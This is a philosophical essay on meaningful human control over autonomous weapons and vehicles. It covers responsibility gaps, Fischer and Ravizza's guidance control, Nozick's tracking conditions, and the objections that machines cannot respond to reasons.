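# Objections to the claim that machines can track human reasons

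## Human control, responsibility and responding to reasons

Meaningful human control is human control strong enough to make someone morally responsible for what a machine does. The phrase comes from the diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons, but philosophers and engineers now use it for autonomous systems in general, meaning machines that select and carry out actions without a human deciding each one, such as self-driving cars. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018)
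proposed an influential theory of this control. It holds that a system is under meaningful human control only if it "tracks" the relevant reasons of human beings, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. This requirement draws on older work on moral responsibility and on knowledge, and much of the later debate is about whether the ideas taken from that work still apply when a machine comes between people and the resulting action.

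### The phrase and the weapons debate

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after a person activates it, so that person may not know what it will strike, or when, or where, as Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The demand for meaningful human control over such weapons goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a short paper on British policy by Article 36, a UK organisation that works on legal limits to weapons. The government had promised parliament that weapons would always stay under human control. But its Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal. The two positions are compatible if "human control" is read broadly enough to include setting the parameters of a mission,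 which somebody always does.

Article 36 answered that setting parameters is clearly not enough, and asked for meaningful human control over each attack. The operator and the planners would need adequate information about the target area, why the system proposes a given object as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator would have to start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack would have to be accountable for the outcome.

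In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credited Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control", but found "human control" in a 2010 statement by a group of experts in Berlin and in a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense. In 2013 the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns told the Human Rights Council that humans should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", as IBTimes UK reported in *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. At a UN meeting of experts in May 2014, many states welcomed the idea as a basis for discussion, while others thought it needed more work. A possible reason, according to UNIDIR, was that people understood "control" differently. Some took it to mean that an operator makes every critical decision, including the decision to attack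 a given target. Others thought that good design and reliable behaviour could be enough, even with nobody watching at the moment of attack.

In November 2026, member states of the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

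Keeping a person "in the loop", who must approve the machine's recommendation or can stop the process, may not be enough to keep humans in control. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) objected that control has to be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person in the loop may be able to influence some parts of the process but not those that matter most morally, or may have too little information and too few options to do anything useful. Even someone whose intentional actions make a real causal difference may lack the psychological capacity to respond properly in the circumstances, or may misjudge what the system can do. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes an operator whose system recommends a course of action without giving her enough information to judge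 whether the recommendation is right. She can intervene but has no way of knowing when she should, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for failing to do so.

### The responsibility gap

If it is unfair to blame the operator for harm a system causes, someone else may be to blame. When no one can fairly be held responsible, the case is called a responsibility gap. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines routinely produce such cases.

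Matthias starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The manufacturer specifies what a device will do, and an operator who uses it according to the specification takes over both control and responsibility. Someone who burns down his house with a properly working candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. A machine that changes its own rules of behaviour in use fits neither pattern. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and falls into a hole while steering by that record. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can answer that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the fatal decision rested on data the vehicle collected after landing. In a more everyday example, an adaptive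 elevator leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting.

Someone may be responsible for a machine's behaviour even if nobody could have predicted it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling unpredictable elevators without properly advertising the dangers. A person can therefore be answerable for selling an unpredictable machine without having foreseen what it would do on a particular occasion. Some philosophers go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist at all. Veluwenkamp points out that even if they are right, it would still matter whether the correct person has the kind of control that responsibility requires.

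Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that humanitarian law requires that someone can always justly be held responsible for deaths in war, and that weapons that make this impossible are therefore impermissible. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, together with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, still listed erosion of accountability among the dangers of autonomous weapons.

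### Guidance control

A theory of meaningful human control thus needs an account of the control that makes it fair to hold someone responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took theirs from Fischer and Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which is about people, not machines. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think that people can be morally responsible even if prior causes determine everything they do. This is convenient for a theory about machines, because someone who bases responsibility on a special human power to escape causation may find it hard to see how people can still be responsible when a machine makes part of the decision.

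Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, uses two examples of driving to distinguish guidance control from regulative control. In the first, he turns his car to the right and could have turned it to the left. In the second, he also turns right, but unknown to him, the steering is broken so that the car would have gone right even if he had tried to go elsewhere. He never tries, so the fault has no effect. He has guidance control in both cases because he guides the car, rather than merely causing it to move as he might by sneezing. In the broken car he lacks regulative control, which is the power to make things go otherwise. He concludes that responsibility does not require regulative control.

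Guidance control requires that the action come from a mechanism that is responsive to reasons and that the mechanism be the agent's own.

Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean roughly the way an action comes about, such as through ordinary practical reasoning. To find out whether a mechanism responds to reasons, one holds it fixed and asks what the person would do if the reasons were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) illustrates why the test applies to the mechanism and not to the whole person. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he wants to. A demon in the shape of Jerry Garcia will make him keep playing if he shows any sign of stopping. If Jimi Hendrix came in and asked him to play guitar instead, Zappa could not switch, because the demon would step in. But the demon has done nothing so far, and the reasoning that actually led Zappa to play would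 have responded to Hendrix's request if left alone, so he plays the banjo freely. The focus on mechanisms matters a good deal for machines, because the way an action comes about can in principle include equipment outside anyone's head.

Responsiveness to reasons involves both recognising the reasons there are and acting on the ones recognised. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure to act with an agoraphobic who sees somebody in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He accepts that he ought to help, but he stays where he is because his phobia makes it extremely difficult to go out.

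The case goes back to an objection that the philosopher Alfred Mele raised against Fischer and Ravizza. Mele describes an agoraphobic called Fred who has not left his house for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, but who would run outside if the house were on fire. Fischer and Ravizza require a fairly robust ability to recognise reasons but only a weak ability to react to them, and one drastic reason to which Fred would react is enough. Their theory therefore implies that Fred is responsible for staying at home, which struck Mele as wrong. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Fred is responsible, though they would not blame him, and they distinguish him from a person with a truly irresistible urge or a person whose brain someone else is manipulating. By that standard the man at the window, who finds going out extremely difficult but not impossible, may well be responsible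 too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven evidently want more responsiveness than the original theory requires, but they leave how much more to the context.

The ownership condition addresses cases of manipulation. Hypnosis, brainwashing or secret brain stimulation could in principle leave someone with a mechanism that responds to reasons. Fischer mentions *The Manchurian Candidate*, the story of a man under secret mind control, and holds that such a man's practical reasoning is not his own. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do so, they must see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them because of those choices, and they must base these beliefs on appropriate evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add the case of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows the procedure is random and has chosen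 to rely on it, so she cannot blame the coin.

### Nozick's account of knowledge

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what responsiveness would be in a mechanism made of sensors, software and people. Philosophers had traditionally equated knowledge with justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier produced counterexamples. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell one of this type, adapted from Jonathan Dancy. A viewer watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final goes to the kitchen for coffee. When she comes back, she sees Federer serving for the match, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. While she was out, it had begun to rain, and the BBC had put on a recording of the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Later the real match resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true and justified, but it is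 not knowledge.

Nozick's account explains why. A person S knows a proposition P when four conditions hold:

1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe that P.
4. If P were true, S would believe that P.

The viewer's belief fails condition 3. If Federer had lost after the rain, she would still have believed that he had won, because the recording would have looked the same. Her belief passes condition 4 only because the recording would have convinced her that he had won whatever the result.

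Conditions 3 and 4 are subjunctive conditionals, claims about what would happen if things were different. The ordinary "if–then" of elementary logic wouldn't work here because it counts as true whenever its first half is false, so condition 3 would hold automatically for every true belief. Nozick wants a dependable connection, like the one between the temperature of a room and the mercury in a thermometer. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the right reading in a room at 20 degrees, but it fails condition 3 because it would give the same reading in a colder room. A thermometer that happens to show 20 now, but could easily have shown something else with the room just as warm, fails condition 4. When both conditions hold, belief and fact covary, or change together, which Nozick called tracking.

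### Two kinds of reason

In Nozick's account, beliefs track facts. What it means to track *reasons* depends on what a reason is, and philosophers use the word for two quite different things.

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone notices it. On the dominant view, it is a fact. To use Veluwenkamp's example, the fact that my grandmother is ill is a reason for me to visit her, and it would be one even if nobody had told me.

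A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts. On Donald Davidson's account, it is a belief and a desire that together cause the action and make sense of it. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes that it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to carry the umbrella but no normative reason. There is disagreement about whether a machine should track motivating or normative reasons.

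### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt responsiveness and ownership into two conditions on autonomous systems, and call both necessary for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the relevant facts about its environment. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who designs, deploys or uses it, and who can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

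Tracing is a familiar idea in the ethics of responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, yet still be responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing from one person's earlier choices to a chain of people. A pilot may be locked into an automatic system that prevents him from avoiding a collision. If he could have checked the system beforehand and did not, responsibility traces back to him. If he did all he could, it may trace back to the people who designed or maintained the system.

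The condition is hard to meet because a single person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits exactly but assume that the commanders are responsible for how it is used. The commanders accept this but overestimate the weapon. No one has both kinds of understanding, so there is still a responsibility gap. Official procedures do not close this gap by themselves. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon, from its ability to comply with the law in that particular battlespace to the chance that the enemy might take over its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage all this merely because the rules require it.

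Neither condition includes Article 36's minimum requirement that an operator start each attack. On the philosophical account, the controlling human can be far away and can have exercised control long before the attack.

Critics have raised four objections to the tracking condition. The first is that only an agent, a being that acts for reasons of its own, can respond to reasons, and a machine is not an agent. The second is that the word "reasons" is ambiguous. The third is that the condition is too vague to apply to an actual system. The fourth is that a system could satisfy the condition even if no human is in control.

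## The case for tracking without a mind in the machine

The tracking condition applies to machines an idea that Fischer and Ravizza developed for people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defend this step without claiming that a machine understands anything. They argue that people act through tools, so a tool can be part of the mechanism that produces an action. The whole mechanism can then respond to reasons even if some of its parts have no mind.

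### Tools as part of the mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of mechanisms inside one person's head, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite cognitive scientists and philosophers of mind who argue that thinking also takes place outside the brain. In the best-known example, from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's "The Extended Mind" (1998), a man named Otto has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks.

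Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that an account of human control should also cover artefacts and engineering systems. If an autonomous weapon is part of the mechanism through which a commander acts, one can ask whether the whole mechanism, including the weapon, responds to reasons.

The argument does not need the extended mind, which many philosophers reject. Someone who thinks that Otto's beliefs are all in his head can still accept a much weaker premise, that a ship's radar is part of how its captain comes to fire. Nobody disputes this, and it is all it takes for the radar to belong to a mechanism in Fischer's sense. A captain with excellent judgement and a broken radar will fire at the wrong things, which is enough reason to assess the process as a whole, wherever the mind ends.

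The "system" in the tracking condition is therefore larger than the machine and includes the human operators, the equipment and the interfaces that support the operators' decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is in the tank. The same gauge tracks the fuel for the old crew, who know about the error and can correct for it, but not for a new crew who don't know about it.

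### Children at the target

To say what responsiveness is, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply Nozick's subjunctive conditions to a military case. A soldier uses some system or method, M, to find out whether children are present at a target. M is a good way of finding out if two things hold:

1. If no children were present and she used M, she would not come to believe that children were present.
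2. If children were present and she used M, she would come to believe that they were.

Neither condition is enough alone, because a method could pass condition 2 by reporting children everywhere, or condition 1 by never reporting any. Software that works with probabilities can still qualify if it is reliable enough for the purpose at hand, but somebody has to decide how reliable that is.

The 2018 paper describes M, the weapon's equipment, as believing or not believing that children are present. This wording is unfortunate because the argument does not need the equipment to have beliefs. In Nozick's theory, the person who uses the method holds the belief, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later refer to the human agent's beliefs. For a weapon that attacks with nobody watching, the argument would have to replace the belief with some internal state that makes the weapon hold its fire.

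A drone that detected children perfectly and fired anyway would meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require "dual tracking", in which the system tracks the relevant facts and also tracks and acts on the relevant moral reasons of the people who deploy it. If the people at the target were young men carrying explosives instead of children, the soldiers could in principle regard them as a legitimate target. The mechanism should detect the difference, and the system should change its behaviour accordingly. If new facts led the people deploying the system to revise their reasons, it should follow the revised reasons.

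In this example, the facts and the reasons change together. The difference is easier to see if only the reasons change. Suppose the sensors correctly detect young men with explosives, but after the launch the commander decides to give them a chance to surrender. If she can no longer contact the weapon and it attacks anyway, it has stopped tracking her reasons even though its information about the target is accurate.

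Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the military robots of 2018 probably could not follow the reasoning that international law requires about whether an attack is necessary, whom it may target and how much harm to civilians is proportionate. They also thought the robots were probably not flexible enough to distinguish civilians who appear to be taking part in armed resistance from other civilians. A weapon that started attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would therefore not have been under meaningful human control. The two writers left open that later weapons might be, given technical and institutional progress and suitable limits on their missions.

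### The wording of the condition

The official form of the tracking condition requires that a decision-making system "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the number of layers of software or devices between a human being and the final effects does not matter, even if those effects are lethal.

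With this addition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a side in a dispute about weapons. Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro argued that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. In a 2016 chapter on NATO's targeting process, Roorda replied that commanders can keep enough control by planning properly, since they will then use autonomous weapons only where they behave as intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda, but they do not trust existing procedures to be enough. Calvert (2025), a transport researcher at Delft, likewise says that people can have meaningful human control over a system without operating it.

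Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not explain the words "demonstrably and verifiably", but these make the condition much stricter. A subjunctive conditional can be true of a machine without anyone being able to know it. With the two adverbs, a weapon that would respond to every relevant reason is still not under meaningful human control if nobody can show that it would. This fits the purpose of the theory, because a commander who cannot find out whether her weapon will respond is hardly better placed to answer for it than one whose weapon will not. They also hold that users have a duty to check whether a system will allow them to do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check impossible or unduly difficult. The definition of control seems to include something like that duty once the adverbs are added.

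The reasons must also be *human*, which is the only explicit restriction on whose reasons count. A machine that responded flawlessly to another machine's goals would not qualify. A system may sometimes fail to track its operator's reasons and still be under meaningful human control, if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of designers, programmers, legislators or other people involved. For instance, an automated car should follow the traffic rules that the public authority has set, and possibly not a driver's own peculiar reading of them.

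The reasons can also be bad ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while serving a bad end, such as when a commander knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack. The condition still has moral content, because deciding which reasons are relevant means deciding which norms the system should follow. Two people could accept the condition and still disagree about whether a particular car meets it.

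A system that fails the tracking condition may be efficient and even achieve something worthwhile. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare its behaviour to that of people under the influence of potent drugs or phobias. These people's behaviour has its causes in a human mind, but they lack the rational control that responsibility requires.

### The missile that looked friendly

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a failure of Goalkeeper, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles. They write that in the Falklands war, the British navy's Goalkeeper classified an incoming Exocet as friendly because it was a French missile, although the Argentinian enemy had fired it. The system responded to the kind of missile and not to whether it was hostile. Its commanders used it to destroy enemy missiles, so by misclassifying the Exocet, the system also failed to track their reason for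 using it.

Britain cannot have used Goalkeeper in the Falklands war. The war took place in 1982, and Britain placed its first order for Goalkeeper, for six systems, in May 1984, as a minister confirmed to Parliament. Almost three years later, another minister still expected that Goalkeeper would "enter service shortly", according to the official House of Commons record (*HC Deb 06 March 1987 vol 111 c731W*).

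The story probably grew out of a rumour about HMS Sheffield, a destroyer that an Argentinian Exocet hit on 4 May 1982. The rumour was that the ship's computers had mistaken the missile for a friendly one. A defence minister told parliament that such allegations were "without foundation" (UK Parliament, *HC Deb 17 February 1983 vol 37 c238W*, 1983). The ministry had an obvious interest in denying them, but a minister later gave a fuller account with a different cause (UK Parliament, *HC Deb 09 June 1986 vol 99 cc58-9W*, 1986). Another ship, HMS Glasgow, detected the attack first. Sheffield's warning equipment missed the same signals because her satellite transmitter was interfering with it, and her crew recognised the threat too late to respond.

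The board of inquiry put much of the blame on people, the UK Defence Journal reports. The ship's anti-air warfare officer was having coffee in the wardroom, and his assistant had also left the operations room. When Glasgow raised the alarm, the principal warfare officer failed to react, "partly through inexperience, but more importantly from inadequacy".

Goalkeeper can still serve as an invented example. As long as only allies have Exocets, a missile's make is a good sign of which side fired it, but it stops being one when an enemy buys the same model. The Sheffield case arguably suits the theory better, because the system of equipment and people together failed to track an approaching missile, and testing the computers alone could not have revealed that.

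### Wolves, huskies and snow

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also mention a system that allegedly confused enemy and friendly tanks because its training pictures often showed one kind under clouds and the other under clear skies. They develop the point more fully with a program that learns to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. In their telling, it classifies every new picture correctly, but it turns out to rely only on snow in the background. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the huskies did not.

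To track the right property, the program must meet three conditions. First, it classifies a wolf as a wolf when shown one. Second, it would not classify a husky or any other non-wolf as a wolf in any of a great variety of surroundings. Third, it would classify a wolf as a wolf in an equally great variety of surroundings. The snow detector correctly classifies a wolf in snow, but it would also call a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf on grass a husky. Its correct answers depend on a proxy, a feature that happened to accompany the right one in the pictures it was trained on.

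In the experiment behind the example, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. Their paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented LIME, a method for showing which parts of an input led a classifier to its prediction. They chose 20 training images by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other images, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

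The 27 subjects were graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky, which are the cases that the subjunctive conditions cover. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or the background as a possible factor in its predictions. After they saw the same images with LIME's explanations, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned the snow.

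So the classifier made mistakes, and its flaw didn't surprise the experimenters, who had introduced it deliberately. This hardly matters for illustrating the concept, and it even helps that they knew what the classifier was responding to. But a deliberately flawed classifier is no evidence that machines often learn proxies by themselves. The study also included few students, as Ribeiro and colleagues admit.

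Another experiment in the same paper is better evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using a standard collection of newsgroup messages. It was right 94.0% of the time on test messages from the same collection, but only 57.3% of the time on web pages they had gathered separately, in equal numbers for each subject. That is not much better than guessing. The classifier had relied on headers and authors' names, which were informative in the newsgroups but useless elsewhere. A second version, trained after they had removed many such features by hand, scored lower on the newsgroup test, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone who chose between the two by their newsgroup scores would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. Nobody had arranged the messages to mislead the classifier, and nobody could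 have detected the problem from its high score.

### Why the machine need not be an agent

A system can track the right property through a proxy. A thermometer responds to temperature only because mercury expands when it gets warmer, so the height of the column is a proxy too. But the height varies with the temperature in nearly all the conditions in which people use thermometers, while snow appears with wolves only in a selected set of pictures.

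Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make an important addition to Nozick when they ask about "a great variety" of surroundings. Philosophers usually evaluate a subjunctive conditional by considering the situations most like the actual one. A program that identifies wolves by detecting snow would pass that test in a zoo that always kept its wolves on snow and its huskies on grass. If the animal in front of the camera were a husky, it would be standing on grass, and the program would call it a husky. Considering a wider range of situations lets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say what is wrong with the program even while its answers are all correct.

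How wide the range has to be depends on where people use the system, and people can change that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car which cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if planners give such cars their own lanes. The planners have recognised a moral reason, the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, and have arranged the road so that the car's behaviour respects it without any improvement in the software.

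The case against requiring a mind in the machine is strongest when combined with Fischer and Ravizza's theory. They describe a person's practical reasoning as a mechanism that responds to reasons, and no one supposes that this mechanism is a second agent inside the person. If part of the mechanism consists of sensors and software, that part seems to have no more need to be an agent than a single brain region does. The tracking condition therefore does not require a machine to have any general capacity for moral understanding.

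Covariation doesn't require a mind. The mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature of the room, and a tracker fund follows the stock market, though neither has a mind. On this view, a mindless machine can likewise help a system respond to human reasons.

However, temperature and share prices are facts, so these comparisons support only half of dual tracking. The defence relies on people somewhere in the system to recognise moral reasons. An operator watching the target can do this as events unfold. If a weapon attacks hours after anyone last had contact with it, people must have recognised those reasons in advance and built the right responses into the weapon or the plan for its use.

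## The view that only agents can respond to reasons

A driver who brakes for a pedestrian sees somebody in danger and takes this as a good reason to stop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require an automated car to be "responsive" to reasons too, but critics can object that the word is only a metaphor when applied to a car. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a person who is responsive to reasons can recognise them and act on them. If a car recognises nothing, calling it responsive means only that its behaviour changes when certain facts change.

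The metaphor is not enough for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory. They distinguish merely causal control from the rational control that grounds responsibility, and responsiveness to reasons is supposed to make the difference. If a machine's responsiveness is just more causation, it is unclear how the two kinds of control differ.

Spelled out, the objection is:

1. To respond to a reason is to treat it as a reason, which means taking it to count for or against doing something.
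2. Only an agent can treat something as a reason.
3. Autonomous systems such as cars and weapons are not agents.
4. Therefore, autonomous systems cannot respond to reasons.
5. The tracking condition requires autonomous systems to respond to reasons.
6. Therefore, no autonomous system can meet the tracking condition.

Most of the literature is about whether machines are agents. But the defence of the claim that machines can track human reasons depends at least as much on what responding to a reason involves and who has to respond.

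### A mine, a car and a driver

A landmine explodes when a child steps on it. The child's presence is an excellent reason for the mine not to explode, but it causes the explosion. A fact that is a reason can therefore cause a machine's behaviour without the machine responding to the reason in any useful sense.

An automated car brakes when a child runs into the road, as the danger to the child requires, and it would have driven on if the road had been empty. A human driver also brakes, but she does so because she takes that danger to be a reason for braking.

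The tracking condition requires more than what the mine does. The dispute is about whether behaving like the car is enough to meet it, or whether someone or something has to do what the driver does.

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why a machine behaves as it does from the reasons for which an agent acts. There are always reasons why a robot did something, since its programming and surroundings explain its behaviour. But a man who misses a lecture because he overslept doesn't miss it for that reason. If he goes to the doctor because he keeps oversleeping, he does act for that reason. Sandis asks whether robots can ever act for reasons, in the light of considerations that they take to favour what they do.

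*Can affordances be reasons* distinguishes explanatory, motivating and justifying (or normative) reasons. The fact that explains the mine's explosion also counts against the explosion. With the car, the same fact both explains and justifies the braking, because engineers designed the car to brake for people. The driver also has a motivating reason.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot have motivating reasons, and that this is an objection to letting them kill. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, which rejects the argument, explains that the objection is meant to apply even to weapons that make moral decisions as well as humans do.

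Purves, Jenkins and Strawser consider two views of acting for a reason. On Davidson's view, the action must come from a belief and a desire, and they hold that a machine has neither. They had in mind narrow weapons systems that could not have played chess or held a conversation, and it is easier to deny that such systems have beliefs than to deny that a talking machine does. Even so, they contradicted Sparrow, who in 2007 had assumed that intelligent weapons would have beliefs and desires, at least in scare quotes.

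The other view, from T. M. Scanlon, is that someone who acts for a reason must take a consideration to count in favour of the action. Scanlon thinks of this as an attitude much like a belief. Mark Schroeder thinks it is less like a belief. In his version, the considerations that people take as reasons strike them as salient, so they find themselves thinking about them when they think about the action. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a machine can have neither attitude because it has no mind in which to hold a consideration.

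Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Something acts for a reason only if its own beliefs and desires cause the action, or only if it takes some consideration to count in favour of the action.
2. Machines have no beliefs or desires, and cannot take anything to count in favour of an action.
3. Therefore, machines cannot act for the right reasons.
4. It is objectionable to leave decisions about life and death to something that cannot act for the right reasons.
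5. Therefore, it is objectionable to leave such decisions to autonomous weapons, however well they choose their targets.

To support the fourth step, they describe two soldiers who kill only legitimate targets. One is a sociopath to whom moral reasons mean nothing, and the other is a racist who kills out of hatred. They expect readers to be uneasy about sending either soldier to war and, for a similar reason, about the weapon. They accept that something else could outweigh this objection, such as evidence that the weapons make far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

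*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers are not ideal either. A weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason may be morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. This may answer the case against the weapons, but it does not help the tracking condition, because the paper accepts that the weapon acts for no reason.

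The comparison with the sociopath is questionable. He is an agent who acts for reasons, though not the ones he should have. If a machine cannot act for any reason, it seems more like the sociopath's rifle, which has no motives to criticize. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser nearly make this point in a note on driverless cars. They admit that asking what a car should do may sound as confused as asking what an avalanche should do, and that it may be more precise to ask what the car's programmers should have designed it to do.

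Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think an autonomous weapon differs from a rifle because it chooses whom to kill. They concede that a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians would therefore be open to a serious objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine, although it would be better in that it spared civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that the people who lay such a mine decide whom it will kill and use its sensors to carry out that decision. The question is then whether these people have the right reasons and whether the mine follows those reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser assume that whatever selects the target has taken over the decision, which the theory of meaningful human control disputes. Even if they are right that a machine has no reasons of its own, the tracking condition requires only human ones.

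### Giving and evaluating reasons

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) start from language instead of action. They rely on Robert Brandom, who holds that to claim something is to commit oneself to it. A person who claims that an object is made entirely of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. If other people challenge her, she is responsible for giving reasons. The commitments extend to action, which Brandom illustrates with a two-year-old who walks into a room and confidently announces that the house is on fire. The child is not about to grab a favourite toy and run, so he has not grasped what he said.

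Applied to machines, the argument runs:

1. To judge or assert something is to commit oneself to it and to become answerable to others for it.
2. Only a moral agent, whom others can hold responsible, can be answerable in this way.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. Therefore, machines cannot judge or assert anything, and so cannot give or evaluate reasons.

Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines are not moral agents because they lack the kind of face and body that would allow anyone to tell real remorse from a show of it. They admit that this is controversial, but say that the rest of their argument works for anyone who has other grounds for denying that machines are moral agents.

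Proponents of this view compare a machine's output to the squawking of a parrot that Brandom describes. The parrot has learned to squawk reliably that something is red whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as she could from a photocell's signal. But the parrot has not described anything, because it does not understand what follows from something being red.

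This does not challenge the factual half of tracking. Brandom grants that the parrot reliably responds differently to different things, which is roughly what Nozick's conditionals require. Sparrow and Flenady also say that a person who observes a machine's outputs over time may conclude that they "track" some phenomenon.

The moral half looks more vulnerable, because it might seem that a weapon must evaluate moral reasons to respond to them. The philosopher Scott Robbins denies that machines evaluate or decide anything. In his view, a machine-learning system finds statistical patterns and uses them to classify its inputs. If it told people that social interaction was bad, it would no more be evaluating social interaction than would a magic 8 ball, a toy that answers questions at random. He may be right, but a good classifier's answers depend on the facts, unlike the toy's, which suggests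 that tracking and evaluating are different things. The conclusion about evaluation is an objection to tracking only if whatever cannot evaluate a reason cannot respond to it, and Sparrow and Flenady do not argue for that premise.

They expect machines to get better at drawing inferences. ChatGPT can already report, at least sometimes, that a red thing has a colour and is not also green. They object that it can neither stop at a red light nor answer for driving through one. But self-driving cars routinely stop at red lights, and there is no obvious reason why one couldn't contain a language model. The theory of meaningful human control doesn't require the machine to be responsible, because its tracing condition assigns responsibility to a human being.

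Sparrow and Flenady similarly argue that a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if a person vouches for it, accepting responsibility for its quality. If someone disputes the output, the person who vouched for it may offer "the machine said so" as an excuse, but remains responsible. They point out that using AI in war would be no less problematic if machines only supplied lists of targets and people routinely attacked them. This is much the same as the complaint about operators who press a button whenever a computer prompts them.

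They are more lenient than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven about what a person must know to vouch for a machine. On their view, it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has found the machine reliable over time. The program that recognised wolves by the snow behind them could have had an excellent record in a snowy place, but it would still have failed the tracking condition.

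Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, combines Brandom's ideas with Stephen Darwall's theory of the "second-person standpoint". According to Darwall, moral obligations arise from demands that people have the authority to make on each other. An enemy soldier who raises his hands, for example, shows that he is no longer dangerous and also demands that the people facing him stop shooting. A machine could detect the raised hands but, on Battaglia's view, could not recognise the soldier as someone entitled to make that demand.

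This goes beyond Brandom, since it identifies a kind of reason that exists only because one person addresses another. However, a commander can recognise in advance that anyone who surrenders is entitled to be spared, and can use only weapons that will hold their fire when someone does. The soldier's demand then affects what the weapon does because a human being respected it. He may still have a complaint about how he is treated if nobody is there to receive his surrender, but the weapon may have tracked the commander's reasons perfectly.

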